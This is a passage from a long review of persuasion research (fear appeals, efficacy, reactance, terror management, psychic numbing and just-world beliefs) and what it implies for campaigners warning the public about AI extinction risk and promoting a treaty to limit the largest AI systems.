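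Kok's group replied that everyone at least agreed that threatening messages have small effects at best on people with low efficacy, unless something else in the campaign raises their efficacy. The remaining dispute was whether the effect on these people is weak or negative. The difference may not matter much to a health agency, since either answer is a reason to raise efficacy. It matters more to someone warning about extinction, who may have no good way to raise efficacy and has to decide whether to speak anyway.

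The critics have another argument, which doesn't depend on backfire. Campaigners can choose among dozens of methods of changing behavior, and a fear appeal mainly changes one influence on it, how much risk people think they face. If people keep smoking because they are addicted, telling them about the risk again addresses the wrong problem. Similarly, a frightening warning about AI might help with people who stay silent because they don't believe the danger is real, but others already believe it and can't see what a phone call would achieve.

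### Does it help to tell people that they can act?

Bigsby and Albarracín's meta-analysis separated two kinds of reassurance that earlier work had mostly combined. Fear appeals with information about response efficacy ("this vaccine prevents tetanus") had an average effect of 0.35 on intentions and behavior, compared with 0.18 for those without it. Information about self-efficacy ("it'll be easy, don't worry") made no visible difference (0.29 with it, 0.31 without). Their practical advice was to "always include positive response efficacy information".

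This contradicts *Sixty years of fear appeal research*, a 2014 review of six meta-analyses, which concluded that coping information matters more than threatening information, and that self-efficacy matters most. It also contradicts Witte's model, in which a fear appeal succeeds only if people believe both that the response works and that they can carry it out.

The evidence against a benefit from self-efficacy information is weaker than it looks from the averages. After adjusting for topic and other content, Bigsby and Albarracín estimated that this information added 0.11, with an interval from −0.29 to 0.50, so it might do nothing or help a great deal. Of the 84 reports they used, only the 1987 exercise experiment by Wurtele and Maddux varied self-efficacy separately from response efficacy. Bigsby and Albarracín also summarize a 2014 meta-analysis by Sheeran and colleagues, which covered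 a wider range of attempts to raise people's sense of risk. The advantage was 0.38 for attempts that also raised response efficacy and 0.98 for those that raised both kinds of efficacy, but each figure comes from only seven or eight comparisons.

Bigsby and Albarracín also compared groups within experiments that gave people equally frightening messages with or without encouraging efficacy information. Adding this information increased intentions and behavior by 0.79 on average, across 19 comparisons with 2,166 people. This is a large effect, close to the 0.71 in *Threatening communication*. However, some of the comparison groups read messages that cast doubt on the remedy, so part of the 0.79 may come from discouraging those groups rather than encouraging the others.

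Advice meant to make people feel capable can also fail to do so. *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* reports an experiment in a Red Cross online course on heart disease, cancer and other noncommunicable diseases. One group watched videos about the risks. Two other groups watched the videos and also got advice on changing their habits, such as how to do squats and judge a serving of vegetables. One got the advice before the videos and the other got it after. Among the 230 participants, most of them in Mexico, the three groups did not differ significantly in perceived efficacy, defensiveness or intention to change. The experiment was large enough to detect a medium-sized effect on intentions but could easily have missed a small one.

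People who felt more capable intended to change more, whichever version they saw. That fits Witte's model, but it could also mean that people who already plan to exercise feel more confident about exercising. The people who felt more capable also scored higher on denial, meaning they agreed more that the course exaggerated the danger. Witte's model predicts that they would score lower.

Lucy Popova, a health communication researcher, reviewed Witte's model in 2012. She found its concepts well developed, but researchers had measured some of them inconsistently and had left a few of its twelve propositions untested. She also pointed out that Witte's most worrying prediction, about people who believe that nothing can save them, is hard to test. A proper test means giving a frightened person reasons to feel helpless, which many researchers consider unethical. This helps explain why Bigsby and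 Albarracín found only eight comparisons, with 543 people, in which a message undermined both kinds of efficacy. The average effect of those messages was still positive, at 0.17, though Bigsby and Albarracín thought there were too few to support a conclusion.

Paul Mongeau, who coauthored the 1984 review with Boster, later repeated their verdict that "none of the fear appeal explanations are consistent with the available evidence". This seems fair as a judgment of Witte's model as a complete theory, but her advice to offer a remedy has much better support than her account of what happens in the minds of people who aren't offered one.

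### A danger that nobody can avert alone

Most of this research concerns dangers that people can reduce for themselves. A tetanus shot protects me whether or not anyone else gets one, but calling my representative about AI barely changes my own risk. I can be sure that I'm able to make the call and that a treaty would work, and still think my call is useless, because the treaty also depends on what millions of other people and several governments do.

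The relevant belief is collective efficacy, which in a democracy consists largely of political efficacy, the belief that ordinary people can influence their government and that it will respond. Researchers who studied anti-nuclear activists in the 1980s linked their activism to such beliefs.

Rogers's multiplication shows why the extra beliefs matter. Suppose a listener is certain that they can make the call, but gives a 30 percent chance that enough others will join in, a 30 percent chance that governments would then agree to a treaty, and a 50 percent chance that the treaty would work:

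1 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.045

If a warning completely convinces this person that the treaty would work, the result rises only to 0.09. If it instead raises their confidence in other people and in governments to 60 percent each, without changing their view of the treaty, the result rises to 0.18. So a campaigner who spends the whole speech on the danger and the details of the treaty may be neglecting the listener's main doubts.

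Higher collective efficacy doesn't necessarily give an individual a reason to act. If thousands of people are going to call anyway, one more call hardly matters, and a listener can feel optimistic and do nothing. Yet people vote and march in large numbers, so many of them evidently either don't reason this way or act from duty, anger or loyalty to friends who are going. Witte's model includes none of these motives.

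Her questionnaire is also hard to apply to extinction. Someone fully convinced of the danger has a threat total of 30, which is subtracted from an efficacy total that can't exceed 30 either. Their score can therefore never rise above zero, so even the most determined activist can't be classified as controlling the danger. Rewriting the efficacy statements to say "we" instead of "I" might raise many people's efficacy totals, but the model has no rule for choosing between the two versions.

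Experiments on private health risks can't settle this. Bigsby and Albarracín sorted messages by whether they claimed that a response works and that the individual can carry it out, but had no separate category for what a group could achieve. They found a small average effect, 0.06, for messages on environmental and social topics. Individuals feeling powerless over shared dangers could explain this, but those messages also differed from the health messages in many other ways.

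Honesty also limits what a campaigner can promise. A health agency can support its claims about a vaccine with trial results, but nobody has tested a treaty that limits the largest AI systems. A campaigner who thinks the treaty has an even chance of working can't truthfully say that it would prevent the disaster, even if saying so would make the warning more persuasive. They can say what the treaty would do, who already supports it and how many more calls might change a particular vote.

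## The view that pressure provokes resistance

Even a campaigner with a workable remedy has to ask people to support it, and some psychologists think this request is what makes warnings fail. Jack Brehm set out this view in 1966 in his theory of reactance, the urge to win back a threatened freedom. If he was right, a listener could believe that AI might kill everyone and that a treaty would prevent it, but still refuse to support the treaty because the speaker told them they had to.

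### Brehm's theory

The theory starts from a freedom, which is something a person believes they can do, think or feel. A student who uses a chatbot every day is free to keep using it. Anything that makes this harder threatens the freedom, and a speaker who says that everyone must stop using AI does so. This threat is separate from the threat in a fear appeal, which is the danger itself. The threat to freedom produces reactance, which should be stronger the more the student values the chatbot.

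Reactance then pushes the student to restore the freedom. *Psychological Reactance and Persuasive Health Communication* (Reynolds-Tylus, 2019) separates direct from indirect ways of doing this. The student can restore it directly by doing the forbidden thing, which here means using the chatbot more. Indirectly, the student might come to like the chatbot more, enjoy watching friends use it, deny that AI is dangerous or decide that the speaker is a fraud. Using the chatbot more is a boomerang effect in behavior, but the student can decide that the speaker is a fraud without changing how much they use it.

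People feel reactance only over freedoms they believe they have, so someone who has never imagined training a large AI model should feel none when a speaker proposes to forbid it.

*Reactance Versus Rationalization* (Laurin, Kay and Fitzsimons, 2012) describes an early experiment in which people rated a record as much more desirable after learning that they couldn't choose it as a gift, even though nobody had frightened them or argued with them. However, people who repeatedly fail to restore a freedom may stop resisting and feel defeated, according to *Don't Tread on Me* (Rosenberg, Coulson and colleagues, 2026).

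### How researchers measure it

For almost forty years researchers inferred reactance from its supposed effects, because Brehm thought nobody could measure it directly. When a message failed, or people did the opposite of what it advised, researchers often attributed this to reactance. This made the theory hard to refute, since the failure was also the only evidence that anyone had felt reactance.

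In 2005 the communication researchers James Dillard and Lijiang Shen ran two experiments, one on flossing and one on student drinking, in which some people read a more forceful message than others. They then compared four models of what happens between reading the message and rejecting it:

- Reactance is counter-arguing.
- Reactance is anger.
- Reactance is both, and each has its own separate effect on persuasion.
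- Reactance is a single state that shows up as both, so their effects can't be separated.

The last one, called the intertwined model, fit the data best on both topics. Rains and Turner later added a fifth model, in which people get angry first and then look for arguments to justify it, but the intertwined model still fit better. In 2013 Rains pooled 20 studies with 4,942 people and again found that it fit best.

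Dillard and Shen measured anger by asking people how angry, irritated, annoyed and aggravated the message made them feel, each on a scale from 0 to 4. They measured counter-arguing by asking people to write down what they had thought while reading. Assistants removed the feelings and irrelevant thoughts, then counted the negative thoughts that remained. This is slow, and some thoughts are hard to classify. For example, a person who writes "Is this claim true?" may be attacking the message or may want to know the answer.

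Neither measure shows why someone is annoyed. Reynolds-Tylus points out that bad grammar or an ugly font in a message can irritate people. Researchers therefore also check whether a sense of threatened freedom predicts the anger and negative thoughts. This check matters for warnings about AI because a computer scientist who thinks the case for extinction risk is badly argued may feel irritated and list objections without minding being told what to do. If researchers measured only anger and counter-arguing, this person would look highly reactant.

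### Why reactance isn't fear control

A clear instruction should reduce fear control because it gives frightened people a way to respond, but it can also provoke reactance, even when the message is calm.

A team at LMU Munich tested calm messages in two online experiments, one with more than 500 Instagram users and the other with more than 1,100. Participants saw posts from a German public broadcaster about the climate effects of things like smartphones and air travel. Some posts gave only facts, while others added moral pressure on the reader to change. The posts with pressure provoked more reactance, but the facts alone also provoked some.

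The comments also differed. People who read the posts with pressure often complained about limits on their freedom, while those who read only facts more often questioned the science or said they had no good alternative to flying. These objections could be reactance in a more respectable form, as the LMU team thinks, or ordinary disagreement.

Fear might even make people less likely to resent instructions. In a 2021 study that *Don't Tread on Me* summarizes, Rosenberg and Siegel found the most reactance among people who felt safe and certain before they received a controlling message. Among people who felt uncertain, a controlling message provoked no more reactance than a supportive one. Uncertainty isn't the same as fear of extinction, but the finding is a reason not to assume that frightened people are especially quick to resent advice.

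### Two ways to word a warning

Here is one invented warning in a controlling version:

> AI could kill everyone within ten years. It is impossible to deny this. You must support a treaty to limit the largest systems, and you must call your representative today.

And here is a version that leaves the choice open:

> AI could kill everyone within ten years. A treaty to limit the largest systems could prevent it. If you want to help, you could call your representative or write to your local newspaper. The choice is yours.

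Both messages describe the same danger and the same remedy. In many experiments comparing messages that differ in roughly this way, controlling language has consistently caused more reactance. *Message effects on psychological reactance* (2025) pooled 33 studies and found an average correlation of .20 between controlling language and reactance, equivalent to a d of about 0.41.

Identifying which words provoke resistance is harder. The controlling warning above both gives orders and claims certainty, and Kalny and Walter (2024), in *Tipping the Scales of Psychological Reactance*, note that experiments often mix the two. Some experiments also add insults. *Don't Tread on Me* cites a study in which teenagers who saw the ad line "Only complete idiots would do drugs" intended to use more cannabis than those who saw a gentler one. They may have been reacting more to the insult than to being told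 what to do.

*An explication of the reactance processing model* reports an experiment with 550 college students that varied three features of messages about exercise and sunscreen. Language that threatened the reader's choice raised reactance, and so did vivid language, but explicit language did not. So campaigners can probably say plainly that they want a treaty, but the graphic detail they often use to make extinction feel real may provoke resistance.

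Talking about losses doesn't seem to provoke reactance either. The 2025 meta-analysis found no difference in reactance between messages about what people would gain by acting and messages about what they would lose by not acting (a correlation of −.02). This is reassuring for people who warn of catastrophe, since they have to talk about loss.

The last sentence of the gentler warning is what researchers call a restoration postscript, a reminder that the decision belongs to the listener. A typical one reads "The choice is yours. You are free to decide for yourself." The results are mixed:

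| Experiment | Topic | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Miller and colleagues, 2007 | Physical activity | Readers felt less threat to their freedom |
| Quick and colleagues, 2015 | Organ donation, on radio | No benefit |
| Bessarabova and colleagues, 2017 | Recycling | Helped after a forceful message, made no difference after a mild one |

The radio postscript was under ten words long, compared with more than fifty in other work, so it may have been too short to notice. *Don't Tread on Me* warns that a postscript can backfire after a gentle message. Perhaps people who hadn't felt pressured start to wonder why the speaker is assuring them that they're free.

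Letting people choose how to help looks more promising. In *Antecedents to psychological reactance* (2015), Reynolds-Tylus and colleagues gave 814 people five ways to save energy or water. They told some to do all five and others to choose the ones that suited their lives. The people with a choice felt less threat to their freedom and less reactance, and the effect on reactance was largest when the message was forceful. A warning about AI could similarly let people choose among a call, a letter, a donation or a conversation with a friend.

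Gentle wording can make a speaker sound insincere, an effect these experiments don't measure. Most people would shout "Get out!" if a building were on fire, so a speaker who says that everyone may die and then adds that it's entirely up to you may sound as though they don't believe the warning.

### Asking individuals or asking governments

Most reactance experiments concern private habits rather than public dangers that only governments can remove. Laura Bilfinger and her colleagues ran two experiments on climate change, which is a closer comparison for warnings about AI.

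In the first study, *Is it Up to Me or Them?* (Bilfinger, Brummernhenrich and Jucks, 2023), 623 people read an online article about reducing the climate effects of transport. The article recommended changes in either the reader's own behavior or policy, and its language was either more controlling or less controlling. People who were asked to change their own behavior felt a greater threat to their freedom, argued back more and supported the recommendations less. More controlling language also made people feel that their freedom was under greater threat.

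In the second experiment in *The effects of fear appeals on reactance in climate change communication*, Bilfinger, Brummernhenrich and Jucks (2024) again compared individual and policy appeals, but also varied how threatening the article made climate change seem. They measured reactance, support for climate action and willingness to discuss the issue with others. The more threatening version frightened people more. Appeals to individuals again made people feel their freedom was more threatened, and produced more reactance, than appeals for policy. The two factors did not interact significantly on any outcome, so there was no sign that fear made people resent personal advice more or made them resent policy.

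Experiments need far more people to detect an interaction than to detect a simple difference between two groups, so this one may have missed an interaction. Both experiments compare appeals only with one another, so they don't show that an individual appeal is worse than no appeal.

A policy appeal demands nothing of the reader today and spreads the burden over everyone, which may explain this result even though a law can force people to change and an article can only ask them. It may also seem fairer to people who suspect that their neighbors will go on flying. The University of Hamburg's *When communication meets reactance* reports that individual appeals also lowered readers' opinions of both the scientists and the activists who made them.

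This is fairly good news for people who warn about AI, because they mostly want governments to act. "Congress should limit the largest AI systems" should cause less resentment than "Stop using chatbots", but the advantage may disappear when a policy would restrict the listener personally.

### Weaker persuasion or the opposite behavior?

Brehm's theory predicts that people will sometimes do what a message tells them not to do. The examples researchers usually give are weaker evidence for this than they sound.

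The best-known study, by Bensley and Wu (1991), found that college students drank more after a forceful anti-drinking message than after a gentle one. *Don't Tread on Me* calls this a boomerang effect, but comparing the two messages can't show whether the forceful one made students drink more than they would have with no message.

Other examples come from bans. Engs and Hanson reported in 1989 that underage college students drank more after the legal drinking age rose from 18 to 21. When the Miami area banned phosphate detergents in 1972, residents stockpiled them and bought them in other counties, according to Slate's *Why soda tax makes us angry* (2010). Mazis (1975) used this case to test the theory. In both examples, people were responding to a law, not a warning. The shoppers also had a practical reason to stock up, since their favorite detergent would soon be unavailable.

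A better test follows people after they get the message. Shorey-Fennell and Magnan (2019), in *Reactance to anti-binge drinking messages*, showed either forceful or milder messages to 244 young adults who had never attended college, and asked them a week later how much they had drunk. The forceful messages made them angrier and produced more negative thoughts, and these reactions affected how much they intended to drink. But the forceful messages had no effect on how much people said they drank during the week. A study this size could miss a small effect, but it doesn't support the idea that people annoyed by a warning respond by binge drinking.

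The evidence that reactance weakens persuasion is much stronger. *Words that trigger* (Ma, Ma and colleagues, 2025) pooled 35 studies with 10,658 people. Its findings generally fit Brehm's sequence, in which controlling language makes people feel that their freedom is threatened, which leads to reactance and then to less persuasion. *Forceful language makes people resist health advice* (Petrova, 2026) found a consistent but fairly weak link between reactance and persuasion, and results varied widely between experiments. The number of forceful features in a message didn't predict how strongly people reacted.

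A rough calculation shows how much persuasion a campaigner might lose by using controlling language. In the 2025 meta-analysis by a separate team, the correlation with persuasion was −.23 for anger and −.18 for negative thoughts, or about −.20 overall. If controlling language affects persuasion only by causing reactance, the two correlations multiply:

.20 × −.20 = −.04

This corresponds to a d of about −0.08. Subtracting it from the average fear appeal effect of 0.29 that Tannenbaum and colleagues found leaves 0.21, so the warning would still work. But subtracting it from Bigsby and Albarracín's 0.06 for environmental and social topics leaves −0.02, which is indistinguishable from zero. Bossy wording might cancel the whole benefit of a warning about a shared danger without doing visible harm.

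The true loss could be smaller or larger. People who already disagree with a message are more likely to get angry at it, so anger probably doesn't cause all of the correlation between anger and weak persuasion. Some of the fear appeals in those averages were surely bossy already. Ma and colleagues also left out experiments on actions that help other people, such as organ donation, which are closer to supporting an AI treaty than most of the health habits they included.

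Political messages can also provoke reactance without backfiring. *Climate Change Consensus Messages May Cause Reactance in Conservatives* (Rode, Dent and Ditto, 2022) found no meta-analytic evidence that telling people about the scientific consensus on climate change backfires, though it may annoy some of them.

### Whose freedom would an AI treaty threaten?

A treaty limiting the largest AI systems would directly restrict the companies and researchers who build them. They would lose a freedom they know about, use every day and value highly, so Brehm's theory predicts strong reactance from them. Most other people would lose no freedom they had thought of as theirs.

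Laurin and colleagues found that people's reactions to a restriction can depend on whether it is final. They told 76 students that experts recommended lower speed limits in cities. Some also read that the government had definitely decided to lower them, and others that the change would happen if officials voted for it, which they probably would. Compared with frequent drivers who read only the experts' advice, those who read that the vote was still to come disliked lower limits more, while those who read that the decision was final liked them better. Students who rarely drove didn't react either way.

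The second experiment asked 258 Americans about a ban on using phones while driving. People said using a phone at the wheel mattered more to them when the ban was likely but not certain in the United States, and less when it was certain. A ban in India had neither effect. The groups in both experiments were small, but the pattern makes sense, because people gain little by resenting a rule they can't avoid and may gain a lot by resisting one that could still fail.

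Opposition to a treaty among the people it would affect may be greatest during the campaign for it, when it could still fail, and shrink afterwards. Becker (2025), writing for the Technical University of Munich, describes research with the University of Vienna that found this pattern for policies such as smoking bans and speed limits. Many people soon stopped resisting once the rules were in force.

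Ordinary users might also feel affected if they think a treaty would take away a tool they rely on. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, which many people had grown attached to, with GPT-5. Users protested under the hashtag #Keep4o, and the company restored the old model within days. Lai (2026) analyzed 1,482 of their posts in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*. Claims about users' rights appeared in 27.7 percent of the posts that mentioned losing a choice and 14.9 percent of the others. They also appeared in about half of the 31 posts that used words such as "forced" or "imposed".

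Lai reads this as a sign of something like reactance. It is only a correlation, and people who write "forced" are likely to write "consent" as well, whatever they feel. The posts came from just 381 accounts. In a larger collection of about 57,000 posts, *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) classified fewer than 10 percent as mainly about user rights and AI governance. Still, some people evidently believe they have a right to keep using a particular AI model. Campaigners who want to limit only future systems would do well to say that nobody will lose the chatbot they have now.

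Some people also feel pressured more easily than others. A 2024 study by Soveri and colleagues found that calling COVID-19 vaccination mandatory instead of voluntary increased reactance only among people who were generally prone to it. *When Visual Communication Backfires* (2025) found in two experiments with pro-environmental images that conservatives felt more threatened by the messages than liberals did, whichever image they saw.

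Reactance can also work in a campaigner's favor. Florida's "Truth" anti-smoking campaign presented cigarettes as a form of manipulation, so that refusing to smoke became a way to assert independence. Campaigners could similarly warn that a few AI companies are gambling with everyone's lives without asking. Someone who hates being told what to do might then support a treaty to get a say. Evaluations of the Florida campaign were positive, but its overall success doesn't show that this framing was responsible.

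## The view that extinction is unlike other threats

Some psychologists and campaigners argue that research on cigarettes and seat belts can't predict how people will respond to a warning that everyone could die. Most smokers know of someone who died of lung cancer and of someone who quit and lived, whereas human extinction has never happened, would leave no survivors, and would destroy everything that dying people usually hope to leave behind. The experiments that Tannenbaum and colleagues pooled don't test this claim directly, since most concerned the participant's own health.

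People who hold this view rely mainly on four psychological mechanisms. Reminders of death may make people cling to what they already believe. The horror of the subject may numb them. Their feelings may not grow in proportion to the number of deaths, and an undeserved catastrophe may clash with their belief that the world is fair. A mechanism supports the view only if it is real and matters more for extinction than for other threats, such as lung cancer.

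### Reminders of death

Jeff Greenberg, Tom Pyszczynski and Sheldon Solomon proposed terror management theory in 1986. They argued that people would find it unbearable to dwell on the knowledge that they will die. In their theory, people protect themselves by adopting a worldview, such as a religion or a set of national values, that makes life seem meaningful, and by gaining self-esteem from living up to it.

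According to the theory, people respond to a reminder of death in two stages. While death is still on their minds, they push the thought away, perhaps by deciding that the danger doesn't apply to them. Once the thought has faded, they defend their worldview and self-esteem more strongly, for example by judging critics of their country more harshly.

Terror management theory predicts that warnings about death push people toward whatever already gives them self-esteem. If an engineer who is proud of building AI hears that it could kill everyone, the theory predicts that the engineer will first dismiss the warning and later become more devoted to the work. But a parent who takes pride in protecting their children might respond by calling their representative, so the theory doesn't predict that such warnings always fail.

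Tannenbaum and colleagues tested this on fear appeals, 89 of which used the word "death". If the theory is right, mentioning death should make advice more effective when following it builds self-esteem, as with dieting to look better, and less effective when following it means giving up a source of self-esteem, such as tanning.

| What the message recommends | Mentions death | Average d | 95% confidence interval | Samples |
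|---|---|---|---|---|
| Something that builds self-esteem | Yes | 0.39 | 0.11 to 0.67 | 15 |
| Something that builds self-esteem | No | 0.22 | −0.04 to 0.47 | 23 |
| Giving up a source of self-esteem | Yes | −0.11 | −0.41 to 0.18 | 18 |
| Giving up a source of self-esteem | No | 0.48 | 0.00 to 0.96 | 6 |

Tannenbaum and colleagues concluded that the data supported neither prediction, because the intervals overlapped. They also rejected a third prediction, that messages about death work better after a delay. The average effect was 0.16 on the same day and 0.35 after more than two weeks, but these intervals also overlapped.

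All these differences are in the direction the theory predicts, and a difference can be real even when the intervals overlap. But the 0.48 comes from only six samples, and a separate regression analysis didn't support the predictions either. The meta-analysis therefore neither confirmed nor refuted terror management theory.

The theory also gives little reason to treat extinction as special. More than a third of the samples involved messages that mentioned death, and those messages had a positive effect on average. If reminders of death weaken warnings, the results of research on smoking and driving already reflect that.

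### Do death reminders make people defensive?

In the theory's own experiments, researchers usually ask participants to write about their death and then measure how strongly the participants defend their worldview. The average effect in a 2010 meta-analysis was d = 0.82, which is very large. Later attempts to repeat the experiments have found much smaller effects.

The biggest replication was Many Labs 4, which repeated a 1994 experiment with more than 2,000 people in 21 laboratories. Participants wrote about either their own death or watching television, then judged an essay praising the United States and one criticizing it. The death reminder was expected to increase their preference for the patriotic essay. The average effect was 0.07, with an interval from −0.03 to 0.17. The effect didn't appear whether or not the laboratories had help from the original researchers. Bayesian Spectacles'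 *A Bayesian Multiverse Analysis of Many Labs 4* reports that reanalyzing the data under many different assumptions mostly gave evidence against the effect.

Sætrevik and Sjåstad also tried to make people more patriotic by reminding them of death, first with 101 people in Norway and then with 784 Americans online, but failed to replicate the effect (*Mortality salience effects fail to replicate in traditional and novel measures*).

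The early results may have looked so strong because researchers left failed studies unpublished. If the true effect were 0.2 and each experiment had 30 people per group, about 22 percent of experiments should show a negative effect by chance. But Replication Index, a blog that checks psychological research for problems such as selective publication, found hardly any negative effects among published terror management studies.

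One part of the theory has held up better. Rife, Lambert and colleagues (2025), in *Registered Replication Report*, had about 3,400 people in 11 countries write about either death or dental pain. Many of them then completed word fragments such as COFF_ _, which can become "coffee" or "coffin". Those who had written about death produced more death-related words, especially if they did the task immediately. A warning of extinction probably makes people think about death, but there is little good evidence that this makes them hold more firmly to their worldview.

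### Psychic numbing

The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton gave a better reason to think extinction is different. In 1962 he interviewed survivors of the atomic bombing of Hiroshima. Many told him they had soon stopped feeling anything, although they knew people were dying around them. Lifton called this psychic numbing and thought it had protected them from overwhelming emotions. He later argued that people who live with the threat of nuclear war numb themselves in a milder way, so that they know the facts without feeling what they mean.

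Lifton also thought that people cope with death through what he called symbolic immortality, the sense that some part of them will continue in their children, their work, their faith or nature. A smoker warned about lung cancer can still take comfort in their grandchildren, but someone who believes a warning that AI will kill everyone can't, because the grandchildren would die too.

Numbing would usually produce a null effect rather than a boomerang. A numb listener might agree that AI could kill everyone, but feel little and carry on as before. This is hard to test because a listener who privately doubts the warning, or who believes it but can't see what to do, would behave the same way. Lifton's best evidence also came from survivors of an atomic bombing, whose experience was very different from hearing a speech. Surveys from the 1980s about the fear of nuclear war are a closer test.

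More recent evidence suggests that thinking about the end of the world doesn't generally make people passive. *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans* (Petrova, 2026) describes a survey of 1,409 American adults by Matthew Billet and colleagues. Nearly a third expected the world to end in their lifetime. Each participant read about one type of global risk, such as nuclear war or unregulated AI. People who thought the end was near rated the risk as more severe and were more willing to support extreme measures against it, such as martial law or spending a huge share of the national budget.

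People who expected humans to bring about the end took the risks more seriously, while those who expected a divine force to do it were less willing to support extreme measures. These are correlations, so they don't show what would happen if a campaigner persuaded someone that the end was near, and people who expect the end may differ from others in ways the survey missed. But if people who expect the apocalypse were typically numb, they should have been less willing to act.

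### Why eight billion deaths may not feel worse

The psychologist Paul Slovic uses "psychic numbing" differently, to mean that people's feelings don't grow in proportion to the number of victims. In a 1992 study, researchers asked three groups how much they would pay to stop birds from drowning in oil ponds. The average answers were $80 to save 2,000 birds, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000.

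A simple formula shows what this could mean for extinction. Suppose the strength of people's feeling depends on the logarithm of the number of deaths:

feeling = log₁₀(deaths)

Under this formula, a disaster that kills 80,000 people scores 4.9, and one that kills all eight billion scores 9.9. The second disaster kills 100,000 times as many people but feels only twice as bad. The formula is just an illustration, and the people in the bird study were even less sensitive to numbers than it implies.

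Many people don't seem to see extinction as a special kind of disaster. In 2019 Schubert, Caviola and Faber asked people to compare peace with a catastrophe that kills 80 percent of humanity and one that kills everyone. Only about a quarter thought the difference between the two catastrophes was greater than the difference between peace and the smaller one. That share rose when the researchers asked people to consider the long-term consequences.

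Insensitivity to numbers explains why a warning of extinction might persuade people less than the stakes would justify, but not why it would persuade them less than a warning about a smaller disaster, let alone why it would backfire. The same insensitivity affects how people respond to famines and earthquakes, so it isn't specific to extinction.

Campaigners often respond by talking about particular people rather than billions. The 1965 fallout shelter experiment partly supports this approach, since people were swayed by danger to their family but not to the nation. However, when the danger was to the listener alone, the more frightening message had an effect of −0.52. That comparison included only 28 men, so chance could explain the result.

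### The belief that the world is just

Many people like to believe that the world is fair and that people mostly get what they deserve. A catastrophe that kills innocent children contradicts this belief, and one way to keep the belief is to deny that the catastrophe will happen.

Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer tested this idea with messages about climate change in *Apocalypse Soon?* (2011). In the first experiment, 97 Berkeley undergraduates rated their belief in a just world and then read an article about global warming. Half read a version that ended with the terrible consequences of warming, and the rest read one that ended with possible solutions, such as new technology to cut emissions. According to Resilience's *Dire messages about global warming can backfire, new study shows*, students who read the bleak ending became more skeptical about global warming, especially if they believed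 strongly in a just world. Students with that strong belief who read the hopeful ending became less skeptical.

The second experiment tried to change people's belief in a just world. Its 45 volunteers, recruited through Craigslist, unscrambled sentences. According to Scientific American's *Why dire climate warnings boost skepticism*, half of them got sentences such as "Somehow justice will always prevail", and the others got ones such as "Often, justice will not prevail". They then all watched a frightening video of children in danger from global warming. Those who had read that justice prevails were more skeptical about climate change afterwards and less willing to reduce their own emissions.

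Neither of these experiments had a group that got no message, though people often cite them as proof that frightening climate messages backfire. In the first, both articles described the danger and only one offered solutions, so the result could just as easily support Witte's advice to include a remedy. In the second, everyone saw the frightening video, so it compared two kinds of viewers rather than two messages.

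The second experiment was also very small, with 45 people in two groups. It had about a one in six chance of detecting an effect of 0.29, the average for fear appeals. The true effect would have had to be about 0.85 for that chance to reach 80 percent. When a study this small does detect an effect, its estimate of the size is usually too high.

Feinberg and Willer came to share this concern. *The Effects of Dire and Solvable Messages on Belief in Climate Change* (Willer, Abeles and colleagues, including Feinberg, 2021), a research plan, described the original studies as underpowered and proposed replications with 6,860 people. Both men also worked on *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages* (Voelkel, Ashokkumar and colleagues, 2026), which included five replications with 3,216 people and found limited evidence that three highly cited messaging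 strategies are persuasive. How often a climate finding is cited is a poor guide to whether it will hold up. Campaigners shouldn't avoid frightening messages on the basis of the 2011 result unless a much larger experiment confirms it.

### Should campaigners talk about jobs and children instead?

The most detailed case against talking to the public about extinction comes from people who take the risk seriously. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) argues that extinction warnings about AI have failed to produce sustained public mobilization, and that campaigners should talk about harms closer to people's lives. Philip Trippenbach and Isabella Scala work at the Seismic Foundation, Jai Bhambra at the campaign agency Blue State, and Rowan Emslie at the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. All four want the public to demand stronger AI regulation. They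 have experience in communication, but also a professional interest in which strategy campaigns choose.

Trippenbach and colleagues cite three psychological explanations for the failure. The first is terror management, which they think makes people dismiss a message as stark as "if anyone builds it, everyone dies". The second is that people underestimate exponential growth, so they find it hard to believe that AI could improve very quickly. The third is the self-reference effect. People remember information better when they can relate it to themselves, but nobody has personal experience of an AI takeover. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence that any of these affects responses to AI warnings.

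Their evidence that mobilization failed comes partly from Google searches. Searches for "AI extinction" peaked in May 2023, when hundreds of experts signed a statement about the risk, but stayed low overall. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until August 2025, when news spread about a teenager's suicide after conversations with a chatbot. This suggests that the suicide story got people's attention in a way the experts' statement didn't. The search data don't show how much support for regulation there would have been without the extinction warnings.

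In October 2025, the paper's new experiment tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans, with three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. In each of 15 rounds, participants saw four messages and chose the ones most and least likely to make them act, for instance by signing a petition. Messages about jobs scored highest, those about children also did well, and those about existential risk came last.

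This is useful evidence about which messages people prefer, but the method can only rank them. It can't show whether any of the 18 messages, including those ranked first or last, made people more or less willing to act. Participants were also predicting their own behavior, and people can be bad at predicting the effects of messages, as the students were when they misjudged how smokers and drinkers would respond to distressing booklets.

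The ranking doesn't fit the proposed explanations very well either. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did better than those about inequality or mental health, though they are more obviously about death, so reluctance to think about death can't be the main reason existential risk came last. Inequality is close to many people's lives, but messages about it did poorly. Existential risk also came fourth among people aged 18 to 24, although the abstract claims it came last with everyone.

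Polling also gives some reason to doubt that people care more about nearby harms. People seem to worry about losing control of AI at about the same rate as they worry about its effects on jobs and relationships, even if they would rather sign a petition about jobs. Trippenbach and colleagues report that about 60 percent of people are concerned about losing control of AI. In Seismic's own survey of five countries, 57 percent were concerned about AI's effect on jobs and 60 percent about its effect on relationships.

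*The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, is hard to reconcile with their argument because they consider it a success. They explain in a footnote that viewers could relate to nuclear war because they knew about Hiroshima and many remembered the Second World War. That may be right, and it would explain why AI extinction feels more abstract. But it doesn't resolve the problem for their argument from terror management, because a film in which an American city burns should remind viewers of death however familiar the danger is.

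Even a successful campaign about jobs might not reduce the risk of extinction. Trippenbach and colleagues hope that public anger about nearby harms will lead to safety testing, independent audits and legal liability for AI companies, which could also help prevent a catastrophe. They admit that governments might settle for shallow measures, such as age limits on chatbots. Similarly, a government worried about unemployment could pay to retrain workers without limiting the largest AI systems.

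### The case for saying it plainly

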